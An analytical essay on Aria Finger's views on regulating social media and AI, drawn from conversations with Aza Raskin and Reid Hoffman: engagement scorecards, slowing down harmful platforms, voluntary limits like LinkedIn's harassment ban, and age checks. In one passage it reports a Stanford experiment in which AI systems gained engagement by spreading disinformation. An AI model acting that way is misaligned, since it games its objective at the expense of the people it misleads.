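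Finger did not say who would set the target, who would audit the result, or what would happen to a company that failed. She spoke of what "we" want a company to hit, but "we" could mean a government agency, an independent panel or the public. The choice matters a lot when the target concerns what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, because the party in power could pick survey questions that flatter it.

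Raskin had earlier proposed a panel of experts that would list the harms of social media, such as damage to children's mental health, and rank companies by how much they contributed to them. The worst offenders' pages would load 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds more slowly. He recalled Amazon finding that every 100 milliseconds of delay cost it 1 percent of its revenue. He didn't want Democrats or Republicans to control the panel and thought it would require a new kind of democratic institution.

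If a social network lost revenue at the rate Raskin quoted for Amazon, it would lose about 4 percent under the longest delay. That may not be enough to deter it, since the AI systems in the Stanford experiment gained about twice that percentage in engagement by spreading disinformation. Engagement and revenue are different measures, but a company has little reason to obey a rule if it gains more from breaking it than it loses in penalties. Finger responded to Raskin's hope that the best technologists would work on the hardest problems, then moved on to AI in the news. Her scorecard therefore still has no penalty, so a company could treat it as advice.

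### When a company can limit itself

Finger supports voluntary limits with the example of LinkedIn, which early on banned users who made sexual advances. She expected the ban to pay off for the company in the long term. Her argument is convincing for this kind of harm, because a woman who gets unwanted advances notices them at once, knows which site they came from, and can leave. A professional network needs her to stay, since employers and colleagues want to reach her there. A rival that tolerated harassment might attract the men LinkedIn had banned, but it would drive away many members it needed more. LinkedIn also had less to lose than some companies would, if Hoffman is right that he did not build it around "engagement for engagement's sake".

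It is less convincing for the Twitter feed. Finger had a choice between a calmer feed and a more absorbing one, and she moved to the absorbing one. A company that offered only the calmer version could lose her to a competitor. Political misunderstanding is even harder for a company to address voluntarily, because much of the harm falls on people who don't use the platform and so can't respond by leaving.

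Chatbots have the same problem even without advertising. When Hoffman objected that OpenAI had no engagement business model yet, Raskin replied that its valuation depends partly on its number of users. With a higher valuation, the company can hire more talent and buy more computer chips to train larger models, which attract more users. A company that accepted less use of its chatbot for ethical reasons could therefore fall behind in technology as well as sales. Hoffman accepted that engagement raised the value of the company's shares, but said this was separate from its business model.

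Finger's two ideas therefore suit different problems. Voluntary rules can work where the people harmed are customers a company needs to keep. A scorecard is more useful where one company's restraint would help its competitors, because it can apply to all the companies at once. Finger did not make this distinction herself.

Finger has trusted a company's restraint over a government's demands at least once, in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. But a military contract clearly shows the problem with voluntary limits, because the department can look for another supplier if one company refuses its demands.

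### Age limits

Finger said many people were talking about restricting users under 18, and that the usual objection was that children would lie about their age. Others had told her that companies know so much about their users that they could easily work out who was under age, and she wanted to "verify that" for listeners.

Hoffman said checking users' ages was relatively easy if no one expected perfection. He thought companies' checks could be about 98 percent effective, though a few bright children would always get through, perhaps with a parent's driving licence. Raskin agreed and suggested putting the check in the device. If Apple stored a user's age securely on the phone, a social media company could get it from the phone without having to know much else about the owner.

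Finger answered "Interesting" to Hoffman and "Fair enough" to Raskin, so the exchange doesn't show that she supports a legal age limit. Supporting one would not contradict her remark about the nanny state, which was about an adult's lack of discipline.

Both men's answers have drawbacks that did not come up in the conversation. If a million children tried to use a service, a filter that stopped 98 percent of them would still admit 20,000. A company that guesses ages from behaviour will also turn away some adults, and has a reason to keep collecting the personal data it uses to guess. Raskin's proposal reduces data collection, but it depends on someone entering the right age when they set up the phone, and many children use a parent's phone.

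Hoffman was much more definite about children than Finger was. He said he had most sympathy for firm regulation where children were concerned, and compared such regulation to child labour laws, which he described as the main limit on capitalism. He wanted technology companies to send parents reports on their children's use of the technology.

### Particular laws and company structure

Finger asked Raskin and Hoffman which regulation they would introduce first if they ran the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, or the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees broadcasting and telecommunications. Raskin listed legal liability, protection for whistleblowers, transparency, and strict limits on children's AI companions that make money from engagement. Hoffman chose transparency and children's safety, then an industrial policy that would use AI and robotics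 to rebuild American manufacturing. Finger evidently thinks a rule could be "positive in the world of AI", since she asked for one, but she did not offer one herself.

She has returned to the subject on the podcast several times. The January 2024 look back at season two included a discussion of whether the government is equipped to regulate AI, according to the running order from Possible. Her comment about institutions the following year suggests that by then she thought it was not.

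In the *Possible* episode *Reid riffs on AI regulation* (2024), Finger asked Hoffman where the United States fits into global regulation and what it could learn from the failures of early social media regulation. The second question is close to her later interest in scorecards, which she and Raskin discussed as a remedy for social media. The episode's description mentions only her questions.

In Possible's *How we regulate AI could decide the next century* (2025), the hosts discussed new state laws on AI and the limits OpenAI had set itself on medical, legal and financial advice. According to the episode description, Hoffman explains the reasoning behind the laws. The description doesn't give Finger's opinion of any of them. In the Raskin conversation, released a week later, Hoffman compared one of these laws, the Illinois ban on AI therapists, to outlawing power looms.

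Descriptions of the 2026 episodes, up to early June, also contain no statement from her for or against a bill. They do include Hoffman's argument, from February, that curing disease depends on regulation as much as on scientific breakthroughs.

In spring 2025, Hoffman defended OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation. Finger's opinion of the plan is not known. Her arguments are about what a company optimises for and which behaviour it tolerates, and changing its legal form settles neither. A public purpose in the charter could help directors defend a costly rule, such as LinkedIn's, to their shareholders, but it would not stop users from leaving for a competitor without the rule.
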